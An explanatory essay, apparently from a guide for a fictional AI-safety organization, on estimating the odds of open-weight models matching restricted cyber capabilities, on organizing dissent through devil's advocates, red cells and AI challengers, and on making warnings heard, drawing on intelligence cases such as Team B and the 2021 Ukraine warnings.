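People are bad at spotting this error. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as separate, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. A table with one row per item may encourage the mistake, because every row looks like new information.

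Before using each ratio, Wexcombe's staff should therefore ask how surprised they would be by this evidence given what they have already seen. If five newspaper stories quote one researcher, or several benchmark results come from one model, the staff should count them once. When they can't tell how much two indicators overlap, they can run the calculation twice, first counting both indicators and then counting only one, and show the director both answers.

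### Estimating likelihoods without a history

For a medical test, researchers can count how often healthy and sick patients test positive, but nobody has a similarly large record of past capability shifts. Korb and colleagues note that when data are scarce, the probabilities have to come from expert opinion, and that an interval may describe the experts' knowledge better than a single number.

There are usually some past cases to count, however. For A, Wexcombe can check how often an open-weight model that came close to a restricted model then matched it within a few months. Eight or ten cases give only a rough figure, but they can show that an estimate is far off. For B, staff can check how many promising training methods from the past two years worked in another laboratory.

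When there are no past cases to count, it helps to ask about likelihood in whole numbers. "Out of 100 futures in which no open-weight model gets there by July, in how many would we have seen this paper anyway?" is easier to argue about than a likelihood of 0.25. People can readily imagine the evidence appearing before a disaster, but they tend to forget how often it would appear when no disaster follows.

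The staff should write down both probabilities when they choose the indicator, before they know whether it will appear. Afterwards they may be tempted to pick numbers that justify what they already believe. They should also specify a date. Confirmed attacks tend to come late, so 0.6 may have been too high a probability for seeing D by early March. If the right figures were 0.3 and 0.1, seeing D would still have had a ratio of 3, but not seeing it would have had a ratio of 0.78 instead of 0.5, and the final forecast would have been 48% instead of 37%.

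Trying different values shows which estimates deserve more work. If A's ratio were 1.5 instead of 3, the final forecast would be 23%, and if it were 6, the forecast would be 54%. Any value of C's ratio from 1 to 1.25 would keep the forecast within about three points of 37%, so refining the estimate for A is more useful than refining the one for C. The director should hear the range as well as the central figure, because the inputs aren't precise enough to support 37% on its own.

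### Combining several people's estimates

In the British trial, most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three people. Adding a fourth or fifth brought no clear further improvement. A small organization can therefore get much of the benefit without involving everyone.

Suppose three members of Wexcombe's staff separately estimate the chance that a new open-weight model will be the first to solve 24 tasks, the chance that new software will get an existing model there first, and the chance that neither will happen by 31 July. Exactly one of these must turn out true, so each person's three answers should add up to 100%. If they don't, a simple correction is to divide each answer by that person's total. In the trial, this worked slightly better than subtracting the same amount from each answer.

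| | New model | New software | Neither | Total | Chance of surprise after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | 30% | 20% | 70% | 120% | 42% |
| Researcher | 20% | 10% | 70% | 100% | 30% |
| Communications officer | 15% | 25% | 85% | 125% | 32% |

The average is 35%. Without the correction it would have been 40%, because the tester and the communications officer had each given probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

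As with the January forecast, they should write down their estimates privately first, but discussion can help afterwards. Korb and colleagues describe the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. For short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities, it has generally done better than open discussion or an average of people's first answers. At Wexcombe, the tester might explain a result that the other two had not seen.

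Averaging can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If all three have read the same exaggerated paper, their average will be exaggerated too, so including someone who uses different sources is worthwhile. Some intelligence agencies have gone further and set up prediction markets, where analysts trade on the outcomes of events. One study found that an American market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than forecasts analysts produced in the usual way. Mandel (2019) advises some skepticism about that result, and about whether the wisdom of the crowd explains it.

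Mandel and colleagues also cite research in which intelligence forecasts were too cautious and became more accurate when researchers moved them closer to 0% or 100%. Wexcombe shouldn't make this adjustment until it has scored enough of its own forecasts to know whether they are too cautious or too bold.

### When none of the hypotheses fits

Updating by odds compares only the hypotheses on the list, so it will favor one even if all of them are wrong. This happened with the Israeli indicator model in October 2023. The model did not include an invasion above ground, so the phones that stayed in range counted against a raid through tunnels and in favor of an exercise. Mandel notes in the 2015 article that the usual form of Bayesian updating assumes a fixed set of possibilities, but new information can change the set.

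The warning sign is evidence that is unlikely under every named hypothesis. Suppose a maintainer tells Wexcombe about a wave of attacks that use previously unknown flaws. The staff give a 70% chance that the attackers are using an open-weight model, a 25% chance that they are skilled people working without AI, and a 5% chance of some other explanation. They then learn that the attacks are too sophisticated for any open-weight model they have tested and too fast for a human team. They estimate that the chance of seeing this was only 2% under either named explanation, but perhaps 50% under some other one.

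| Explanation | Before | Probability of the new evidence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | 70% | 0.02 | 32% |
| Skilled people | 25% | 0.02 | 11% |
| Something else | 5% | 0.5 | 57% |

The 57% is only a rough guess, because nobody can say exactly how likely the evidence is under an explanation that nobody has described. It is still a reason for the staff to stop calculating and look for new explanations. Perhaps the attackers have stolen a restricted model, or are using one through an ordinary customer's account. The staff should add both possibilities to the list and reassess all the earlier evidence, since observations that seemed irrelevant may now matter.

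If the staff had given "something else" a probability of zero at the start, no evidence could have raised it, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero.

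## Organizing disagreement: devil's advocates, real dissenters and red cells

When none of Wexcombe's explanations fits the evidence, one of its staff may already know a fact that points to a better explanation, but this helps only if that person mentions it. In experiments, groups often overlook facts that only one member knows, and they overlook fewer when members disagree. Disagreement is hard to arrange when staff think alike, so many organizations assign someone to disagree.

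### Why groups overlook what one member knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight strengths and four weaknesses, and each rival had four of each. When every member read all of this, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member's sheet listed all four of the best candidate's weaknesses but only two of his eight strengths, a different two for each member. Together the members still had the full list, and the researchers had warned them that their information might differ. Only 18% of these 38 groups chose the best candidate.

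Discussion made the mistake more common. Where all four sheets favored the same rival, 61% of members preferred him before the discussion and 75% afterwards. Stasser and Titus give two reasons. A fact that four people know has four chances of coming up, and people tend to mention facts that support the choice they already prefer. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile, because the group can identify the best choice only by combining what its members know separately.

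Suppose four Wexcombe staff are deciding whether to keep testing models or move people to help software maintainers. All four know the same three facts in favor of continuing the tests. Each also knows one fact in favor of moving people that the others don't. The tester has seen a new benchmark score, for example, and the researcher has read about a cheap training method. If each person independently has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows.

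| | Facts for keeping the plan | Facts for moving people |
|---|---|---|
| What each person knows | 3 | 1 |
| What the group knows | 3 | 4 |
| What an average discussion mentions | 2.3 | 1.2 |

If the facts count equally, the group's evidence slightly favors moving people, but the staff hear almost twice as many reasons to keep the plan.

### What disagreement adds

Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members started out divided, so in some groups they gave some members sheets favoring one rival and the others sheets favoring another. But only 12% of those groups chose correctly, compared with 24% of the groups whose sheets all favored one rival. However, people did not always prefer the candidate their sheet favored, so many of the groups didn't have the intended mix of opinions.

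In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by first asking people for their preferences, then using the answers to form groups. In their experiment, 135 groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the other three each had four strengths and six weaknesses. Each student's information sheet made the best candidate look slightly worse than the others. The researchers told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew some facts the others didn't.

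| Before the discussion | Groups that chose correctly | Facts about the best candidate that came up |
|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 | Not reported |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) | 46% |
| They disagreed, and nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) | 58% |
| They disagreed, and one member was right | 26 of 42 (62%) | 77% |

Disagreement helped even when nobody was right. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of all the facts instead of 54%. They also spent less of the time repeating facts that everyone knew or that supported the speaker's preference. One group that agreed stopped after its members found that they preferred the same candidate, without mentioning any facts.

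While members of a divided group argued about their favorites, they also brought up facts about the candidate nobody had chosen. Statistically, this accounts for the divided groups' better results. A member who already preferred the best candidate had a more direct effect, by keeping that candidate under discussion. Groups with one dissenter chose correctly about as often as groups with three different opinions (44% and 43%). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues still recommend a wider mix of opinions, because it is more likely to include someone who is right and because a lone dissenter may keep quiet.

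The benefit of disagreement among members who were all wrong is less certain than the benefit of having one member who was right. A difference as large as that between 7% and 26% would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers also could not assign people's preferences at random, so the members who preferred the best candidate despite a misleading sheet may simply have been better judges. The students faced a problem with a known answer and had all the evidence between them, whereas Wexcombe's staff can't assume that their combined evidence is enough.

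The result in the first row may be the most useful in practice. Every group succeeded when all its members had all the facts, so an organization should circulate its evidence before organizing disagreement. Disagreement matters more when there is too much evidence for everyone to read. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* lists two other things that help: asking people before the meeting to recall what they know, and telling them what each colleague is an expert in.

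### Assigned and authentic dissent

An authentic dissenter holds the opposing view, while a devil's advocate is assigned to argue it and may not believe it. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared the two by the number and quality of solutions that people produced. Authentic dissent did better whether the devil's advocate was known to agree with the assigned argument, was known to disagree with it, or had an unknown opinion. Since even an advocate who believed the argument did worse, the assigned role itself seems to weaken the challenge. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more reasons for their original opinion.

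Charlan Nemeth, who led this research, told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that she thinks people reconsider an issue because they are facing someone who really believes something different. They can't have a real argument with someone who is pretending, even if that person makes the same points.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and observed what information they looked for. Groups tended to seek support for the option they already favored. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. The experiment measured bias in the search for information, so it doesn't show how much disagreement would have improved the groups' decisions.

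A devil's advocate may still help a group that is already divided. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option. An organization with a real dissenter could therefore let that person argue their own case and give the devil's advocate role to somebody else.

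Most organizations have no real dissenter at hand, and a devil's advocate is usually better than nothing. A 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, as summarized by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation that sampled more than 2,000 studies, found moderate to strong evidence for the technique. That finding calls for some caution, because the dissertation was just as positive about the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which later trials don't support. But a 2023 review of the experiments also found support for devil's advocacy.

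Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested devil's advocacy on groups whose members each had different clues to a murder. In some groups, one member had instructions to question assumptions and encourage the others to think differently. These groups did better than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues caution that the benefit may be smaller when the facts everyone in the group knows point more strongly to the wrong answer, which is when an organization most needs help. Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, reports that advocates in his other work did more good by opening up new options than by finding faults in existing ones.

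Some of the benefit of a devil's advocate may come from the structure the role gives a meeting. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups using a formal advocacy procedure discussed more information than groups that talked freely. An organization could get part of this benefit just by setting aside time for the case against its plan.

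Nemeth describes a more demanding version used by an investment firm, Finchwood Capital. After deciding to buy a stock, its staff spend several days writing a paper on why the decision is wrong, then answer questions about it. She considers this about as close to authentic dissent as an organization can get without a dissenter. The interview does not compare the firm's results with and without the practice. Wexcombe could reserve it for decisions that would commit most of its staff for months.

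### The CIA Red Cell

Some organizations use a red cell to challenge assumptions. It works apart from the main analysts and may also play an opponent. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, set one up within two days of the September 11 attacks. According to the blog Isegoria, he told its founders, "Tell me things others don't and make [senior officials] feel uncomfortable." The CyberWire's *The Red Cell* describes its members as people willing to take their analysis "to a whole new zip code".

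In an article on the CIA's website, Clement says the Red Cell's members were mainly the agency's own analysts, and that some analysts have since joined for temporary tours. They wrote about terrorism at first, but later covered most subjects. Because the cell is a semi-independent unit inside the agency, its members are well placed to see secret material that most outside critics can't.

The Red Cell's job is to raise possibilities, so its papers don't have to give the agency's best judgment. One of them, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, considered what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Readers can find such a paper useful without believing the scenario is likely.

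This also makes the Red Cell's effect hard to measure. Clement says it plays an important role in challenging assumptions, and its survival suggests that successive directors have valued it. But none of these sources reports how many decisions it changed or how its accuracy compares with that of the main analysts. A paper that describes a "what if?" scenario without giving a probability can't be right or wrong. A safety organization could avoid this problem by asking its red cell to estimate the probability that each scenario will happen by a stated date.

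### Team B

In 1976 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, wanted to test the CIA's estimates of Soviet military strength. CIA director George H. W. Bush agreed to an experiment in competitive analysis. CIA analysts (Team A) and outside experts (Team B) independently studied the same material on three issues, according to a defense of the exercise reproduced in SourceWatch's *Team B Strategic Initiatives Panel*.

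Team B therefore had the access that outside critics usually lack. The historian Richard Pipes led its panel on Soviet objectives. Team B's weakness was its members, whom Bush chose and Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes as "not known for underestimating the Soviet threat".

The panel's December 1976 report argued that the agency's methods had led it to misjudge Soviet aims. The faults it found included rivalry between agencies and a habit of studying each Soviet weapons program in isolation, according to the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints extracts. The institute thinks some of these faults persist in American intelligence.

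The US Senate Intelligence Committee later reviewed the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*. It accepted that outside review was legitimate and that Team B made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But it found those criticisms less valuable than they might have been, because the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. A panel whose members all lean the same way may replace one prevailing assumption with another.

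Bush himself came to conclude that the method "lends itself to manipulation for purposes other than estimative accuracy", according to the encyclopedia article *Team B*. The article also quotes a critic who examined the panel's specific claims about Soviet weapons and considered all of them wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee did not try to judge which team's estimates were correct.

If the critic is right, Team B was a poor source on Soviet weapons. But neither its failure nor the Red Cell's long life shows whether competition generally makes estimates better or worse. Case evidence can't settle that question, because nobody knows what the CIA would have concluded without the challenge. It can reveal flaws in how an organization sets up a challenge, such as Team B's one-sided panel.

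### AI systems as challengers

An AI system has no career or friendships to risk by arguing against a plan. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI dissenter with 48 people in 12 online groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus. The groups chose whom to promote and which company to hire, and instructions encouraged the junior to prefer a different option from the seniors. In one condition, an AI system built on GPT-4o posted an argument against the emerging consensus about every eight messages.

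People were more satisfied with the discussions that used AI. On a seven-point scale, their average rating rose from 5.10 to 5.55 for the process and from 5.31 to 5.89 for the outcome. One junior participant said it helped not to be the only person with a different opinion. People also felt slightly safer speaking up, but that increase was small enough that it could have been due to chance. One senior participant found the AI useful at first but increasingly ignored it.

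Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the groups decided correctly, and a group can be satisfied with a bad decision. The experiment is a reason to try AI challengers where junior staff feel outnumbered, but it provides no evidence that the challengers make an organization's judgments more accurate.

Language models tend to favor their own output when judging written work, so a model might rank its own objections above a better one from a colleague. Staff can use AI to suggest objections but should decide for themselves which ones matter.

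Wexcombe could use its own past decisions to test an AI challenger. Staff would choose ten plans that went wrong and ten that went well, and give the model only what they knew at the time. They would then count how often the model's five main objections to a bad plan included the problem that occurred, and how often it raised serious objections to the good plans. Internal plans are best for this, because a model may have learned in training how public events turned out. If the model finds the real problem in six of the ten bad plans but also raises serious objections to all ten good ones, staff can use it to generate ideas but shouldn't treat its objections as evidence that a plan is bad.

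### Choices for an organization whose staff share a worldview

People often join a safety organization because they already believe that AI is dangerous, so its staff may have few important disagreements. Hiring people of different backgrounds won't necessarily change this. Nemeth points out that American presidents often choose cabinets whose members differ in sex and race but think alike.

Wexcombe should first look for disagreement among its own staff. The five private estimates behind January's forecast ranged from 5% to 35%. The people who gave the lowest and highest estimates are real dissenters, although the median doesn't show their disagreement. The director could ask both to explain their reasons before anyone else speaks.

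If everyone's estimates are close together, Wexcombe could pay two outsiders for a few days' work each quarter. One might be an engineer who builds open-weight models and thinks people exaggerate the danger, and the other a security researcher who expects attackers to have the skill within weeks. Choosing people who disagree with the staff in opposite directions would avoid Team B's mistake.

The same outsiders should keep coming back so that they get to know the group, because Wexcombe's evidence is usually divided among different people. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found that groups of strangers did best at solving a mystery when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when the clues were divided among the members.

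A personality test might help find people willing to object. *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?* (McIntyre, Hales and Moon, 2026) presents a 26-item measure of the tendency to dissent, developed through four studies with 1,481 people in total. However, someone who enjoys arguing may still share the prevailing assumption, so Wexcombe should also ask candidates for their forecasts.

None of these experiments compares permanent devil's advocates with rotating ones. A permanent advocate has time to learn the evidence, but colleagues may stop listening, as one senior did with the AI. Rotating the role teaches the skill to more people and keeps the unpopularity from falling on one person, though a newcomer may miss technical errors. With 30 staff, Wexcombe could choose a different devil's advocate for each major decision and keep its two outsiders for at least a year.

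Challengers need to see the original evidence, including test logs and failed experiments. A summary leaves out whatever its writer thought unimportant, so a writer with a mistaken assumption is likely to omit the evidence against it. Wexcombe can't show outsiders every software flaw that maintainers haven't fixed yet, but it can tell them what it has withheld and how that might affect their conclusions.

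Before a meeting, everyone should privately write down their preferred choice and the facts for and against it. Someone then reads out all the facts before anyone hears the votes, and the director speaks last. This makes facts that only one person knows much more likely to come up. If the vote is unanimous, the group may still be right. The 28 groups that agreed in the pilot experiment did badly because the researchers had chosen groups that agreed on a wrong candidate. But people who agree tend to stop talking early, so the director should ask for a written case against a unanimous decision before making it final.

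The director should also have to answer serious objections in writing, within a week. Israel's devil's advocate could send papers to senior leaders, but apparently nobody had to reply. In each reply, the director should say which points they accept, how staff will check the others, and what result would change the plan.

Suppose one of the outsiders objects to indicator A, the open-weight model that solved 20 of Wexcombe's 40 tasks. Researchers have since published descriptions of many of the flaws in those tasks, so the model may have learned the answers in training. The director agrees to test the model on ten new tasks with unpublished flaws, which might take two days. If it solves about five, the objection is much weaker, and the forecast stays near 37%. If it solves none, the staff stop counting A as evidence, and the forecast falls to about 17%.

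The practice has become a ritual if challenges regularly come after the real decision, or if the advocate raises only objections that the director can easily answer. It is also a bad sign if staff can't explain the opposing case a week later, or if a year of challenges has changed no forecast, test or budget. A quota for changed plans would only encourage trivial changes.

To find out whether the challenges improve accuracy, Wexcombe can record its forecast before and after each challenge and later compare the Brier scores. A few dozen questions would give only a rough answer, because the forecasts will often change only slightly. If the forecasts made after the challenges are consistently worse, the director should change the challengers or stop the exercise.

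## Getting a warning heard and believed

The open-weight model solves five of the ten new tasks, so Wexcombe's estimate stays at 37%. Somebody now has to tell the director, who remembers two earlier false alarms. A sound argument and direct access may not be enough, since Israel's devil's advocate had both in September 2023 and apparently persuaded nobody.

Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, treat a warning as an attempt to persuade and ask why some attempts succeed, whereas most accounts of ignored warnings blame the leaders who ignored them. The chapter opens their book *Warning about War*, which examines warnings about Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine between 1994 and 2014. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, called for a clearer distinction between signs of a coming conflict and warnings about it. At Wexcombe, a benchmark score in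 a log is only a sign until somebody tells the director what it means for the plan, which makes it a warning.

### What makes a warning persuasive

Experts, who rarely hear warnings, tend to judge them by their evidence, but senior officials hear them constantly, often with a request for money attached, and learn to ask what the person warning them stands to gain. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, found that the people officials listened to usually had a good track record and some trust from earlier personal contact. They knew what the leader cared about, shared the leader's broad political outlook, and were willing to take some professional risk.

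Of these advantages, only the track record is much help in judging whether a warning is true. The findings are therefore better advice for people who give warnings than for people who receive them. For example, a leader who listens mainly to people with a similar outlook will miss what others know.

One of the most successful warnings in the research described both the suffering a conflict would cause and how the conflict would affect evangelical Christian voters and the next election. A tester at Wexcombe may be fascinated by the jump from 9 tasks to 20, but the director will probably care more about how long maintainers have left to fix their software.

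Leaders also compare each new threat with one they remember. In 2001, fresh memories of the war in Kosovo helped governments act early to prevent ethnic conflict in Macedonia. In 2020, many British officials remembered being accused of overreacting to swine flu in 2009. Wexcombe's director will think of the two earlier scares, so the tester should explain how this case differs, for example by pointing out that the model also solved tasks it couldn't have seen.

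Timing is harder to get right. Convincing evidence tends to come late, and warnings based on earlier, weaker evidence seldom prompt a decision. Better wording won't remove what Proctor calls a paradox, but the person giving the warning can ask for a smaller commitment. At 37%, the director might refuse to rewrite the year's plan but agree to lend the maintainers two testers for a month.

Proctor also describes a trade-off in how often to warn. Leaders stop paying attention if staff report every small change in a forecast, but they may think nobody is watching a threat if staff wait until it crosses some threshold. Wexcombe could record small changes in its monthly log and reserve the word "warning" for messages in which staff ask for a decision.

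Meyer and Proctor disagree about whether a warning should recommend a response. Meyer found that leaders are more receptive to warnings that include something they can do today, ideally a range of options. He thinks Imperial College's model of COVID-19 was influential partly because it estimated deaths under different policies. Proctor wants intelligence officers to prompt a decision without recommending one, because governments expect intelligence to stay neutral on policy. A short list of options, including doing nothing, largely satisfies both. The list should include at least one option that seems politically impossible, because such options may otherwise be neglected. British officials at first considered a lockdown inconceivable and didn't study it in depth.

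Meyer bases this advice on case studies, and Proctor bases it on earlier writing and conversations with practitioners. Neither tested it by giving similar leaders differently worded warnings. The advice is plausible, and most of it takes little effort to follow.

### The warning before Russia invaded Ukraine

In October 2021, four months before Russia invaded Ukraine, American intelligence indicated that Russia was likely to launch a major attack. British officials grew worried around the same time, when Russian units that had gone to Belarus for an exercise stayed there with large stocks of ammunition. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) describes how the two governments then tried to convince everyone else.

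In November, according to Stars and Stripes (2022), American officials privately showed European allies maps of where Russia would place its artillery and its ground, air and naval forces. On 3 December The Washington Post published details of Russia's plan, including a force of up to 175,000 troops. In January the American government said publicly that Russia might fake a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invading and was recruiting people to take over the government in Kyiv.

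American officials were more careful about Putin's intentions than about dates. Into January they still believed that he had not made a final decision, and President Biden said only in the last week before the invasion that he was convinced Russia would attack. Officials had suggested 20 January and 16 February as dates for the invasion, which came on 24 February. The error made little difference to anyone's preparations, but the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service later recalled that the Americans and British had been wrong about the timing before. Officials would have avoided this problem by giving a probability that Russia would attack by the end of March.

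For *Blinded by Bias* (2025), Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues interviewed 44 senior officials and classified 22 NATO members by their beliefs and actions.

| NATO members | Thought a full-scale invasion likely | Gave Ukraine military support before it |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve, including France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands | Not until very late | Hardly any |
| Norway and Romania | Yes | No |
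| The United States, Britain, Canada, the Czech Republic, Poland and the three Baltic states | Yes | Yes |

Governments that believed the warning were much more likely to act, though two of them still sent no weapons. Reluctance to act may also cause disbelief, because a government that doesn't want to send weapons has a reason to doubt that anyone will need them.

The doubters had not seen all the evidence, because the United States withheld the original intercepts from many European allies to protect its sources. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, thinks this added to the distrust left over from Iraq, especially as French and German spies probably had less access to the Kremlin and couldn't check the claims themselves. Commercial satellite images let anyone confirm that the troops were there, but didn't show what Putin meant to do with them.

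French military intelligence understood Russia's buildup well. It expected conquering Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options. It was right about the cost but wrong about Putin's willingness to accept it. It changed its mind only on the evening before the attack, because of intelligence from allies. A former Dutch official told Sweijs and colleagues, "It was just beyond imagination that anyone would be so stupid." The interviews took place after the invasion, so officials may have misremembered how sure they were.

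Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, worried about the harm done by warnings of a Russian invasion, even though they proved correct. He put the economic cost of the invasion scares at more than $15 billion, feared that panic would make people flee the country, and asked Biden to "calm down the messaging". His army chief wanted to mobilize faster, but political objections held him back. Ukrainian officials also expected the main attack in the east, where fighting had gone on since 2014, and took the Russian troops north of Kyiv for a diversion. When the invasion began, Russian forces outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by 12 to 1.

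The warning did not prevent the war. Secretary of State Antony Blinken, quoted by Tufts University, claimed that publicity delayed it by at least a week, but outsiders can't check that claim. The warning helped Ukraine's supporters prepare. Gustafson and colleagues credit it with strengthening the case for sanctions and for sending anti-tank weapons, which proved very important. Publishing Russia's planned pretexts may also have stopped it from using some of them.

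In an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, a former American intelligence officer argues that governments still did far too little, because the toughest sanctions and most of the weapons came after Russia invaded Ukraine. By then the writer was leading intelligence at a large company, which took its team's warning seriously and moved staff out of Ukraine in time. The company's decision was much easier because moving staff could not provoke Russia, whereas several governments feared that sending weapons might.

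American analysts were also wrong about what would happen after the invasion. They thought Kyiv could easily fall, and the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency later admitted he had misjudged Ukraine's will to fight. Sweijs and colleagues believe that allies were less willing to send weapons because they expected a quick Russian victory. If so, the forecast of Ukraine's defeat discouraged some of the help that the warning of invasion should have brought. A warning should therefore give separate probabilities for the event and for each important consequence.

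### The parts of a usable warning

| Part | What to write | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One event, with a date and a way to tell whether it has happened | Nobody can act on it or score it |
| Probability | A number, a range and the previous estimate | Readers supply their own number |
| Evidence | The two or three facts that matter most | The reader has to rely on trust alone |
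| Strongest contrary reading | The best reason to doubt the estimate, and what the figure would then be | The reader finds the weakness later and stops trusting the writer |
| Time left | When the event could happen, and how long a response would take | The reader puts the decision off |
| Decision and owner | One question, a deadline and the person who must answer | Everyone agrees and nobody acts |

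Stating odds in numbers matters because people interpret words for likelihood differently. In 1951 American intelligence called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". The CIA analyst Sherman Kent later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Scolobig (2022) also recommends stating in the warning how confident its writers are. Wexcombe can do this by giving a range of probabilities.

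Wexcombe's warning might read:

> **For decision by the director, 12 March.** We put the chance at 37% (range 23–54%) that by 31 July anyone will be able to download a model that finds software flaws as well as January's best restricted model. In January we said 15%. The best open-weight model now solves 20 of our 40 tasks, up from 9, and a new paper describes a cheap way to teach this skill. If the open-weight model's developer used the paper's method, we have counted one advance twice, and the chance is 26%. Nobody has confirmed an attack. A release could come any week, and maintainers need about eight weeks to fix the flaws we have reported. We need a decision by 19 March on whether to lend the maintainers two testers for a month.

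The director had planned a larger move if the estimate reached 40%. It is 37%, so the staff ask for only two testers. They leave out the alarming press coverage, which barely affected the estimate.

Someone should also deliver the page in person. According to the University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?*, a warning shifts some responsibility to people who did not ask for it, and they may see it as an attempt to avoid blame. They are sometimes right. Proctor says agencies often add a line of warning to the end of a routine report mainly as insurance against later criticism. A dated page with a named recipient also leaves less to argue about afterwards. Michaels writes in *Caught off guard?* that critics accused Germany's foreign intelligence service of failing to warn strongly about Ukraine, and that its officials replied that nobody had heeded them.

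### Getting past a manager

In Israel, V's reports went no further than an officer who thought the scenario was imaginary. To prevent this, an organization needs a second route that staff can use without asking permission. At Wexcombe, a manager could add comments to a warning but not edit it, and would have two working days to pass it on. After that, the writer could send it straight to the director, or to a named board member if the director was blocking it. The director would reply within a week, as for any serious objection. Asking for the same one-page format would discourage people from using the route for ordinary complaints.

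A reply to a warning has to come quickly enough to be useful. The US State Department has a dissent channel through which staff can write to senior leaders without their supervisors' approval. Its rules forbid retaliation and call for a full reply, normally within 60 working days. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left. Kabul fell about a month later, well before the 60 working days were up.

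People without such a route may go public. Meyer gives the example of Mukesh Kapila, a senior official who risked his career in 2004 by warning about Darfur on BBC radio. In 2020 the US Navy removed Captain Brett Crozier from command of an aircraft carrier after he sent a warning about COVID-19 on board to too many people. Meyer is probably right that some warnings need this kind of courage, but an organization that depends on it will hear only from staff who are willing to risk their careers.

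Junior staff have the most to lose from giving a warning. Anonymity would rarely protect them at Wexcombe, where 30 people know who ran which test. If someone bypasses their manager to give one, the director could have somebody else decide that person's next pay rise and contract. A senior colleague could present the warning, with the junior author there to answer questions and correct mistakes.

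Russia's preparations for invading Ukraine suggest that fear of a leader can keep warnings from reaching him. Some Russian soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. At a televised meeting just before the war, Putin humiliated his foreign intelligence chief until he agreed to support recognizing two breakaway regions of Ukraine. Gustafson and colleagues infer that officials had learned to tell Putin what he wanted to hear, including that Ukraine would be easy to absorb.

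### When a reasonable warning proves false

If Wexcombe's 37% is accurate, the event will probably not happen. If someone gave five independent warnings, each accurately put at 37%, there would be about a 10% chance that none of the five events happened (0.63⁵). If a director punished that person, everyone else would learn to wait until they were certain before giving a warning.

An article in The Cipher Brief argues that leaders already have an incentive to wait, because acting on a false warning visibly hurts the person who acted, while the blame for ignoring a true one is spread across the institution. The article recommends that senior leaders defend staff who acted prudently on sound intelligence. At Wexcombe, the director could tell the whole staff that the two testers' month of work was a reasonable precaution, and give the warning's author the next difficult question.

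The director should still review what happened, mainly to check whether the estimate was reasonable on the evidence available in March, whether the author disclosed its weaknesses, and whether the author lowered it when the evidence changed. If so, the director should thank the author and record the score. If, over many warnings, the events someone rates 40% likely happen only one time in twenty, the director should help that person make better estimates and give their warnings less weight in the meantime.

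### Staying close without losing independence

Meyer's findings favor messengers who already know the leader and share the leader's outlook. Proctor similarly suggests that the best messenger may be a trusted member of the leader's inner circle or the briefer who sees the leader regularly. But someone who depends on a leader's trust may start to soften bad news or supply evidence for what the leader already wants to do.

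The official Chilcot inquiry found that, before the Iraq war, the British government's public statements conveyed more certainty about Iraq's weapons than the intelligence assessments behind them. An earlier review, the Butler Report, called for a clearer line between assessment and advocacy. An organization can draw that line by separating the two jobs. The analysts settle the probability and the strongest contrary reading before anyone discusses how to present them. The person who presents the warning may choose the timing, examples and wording, but may not change the probability or leave out the doubts.

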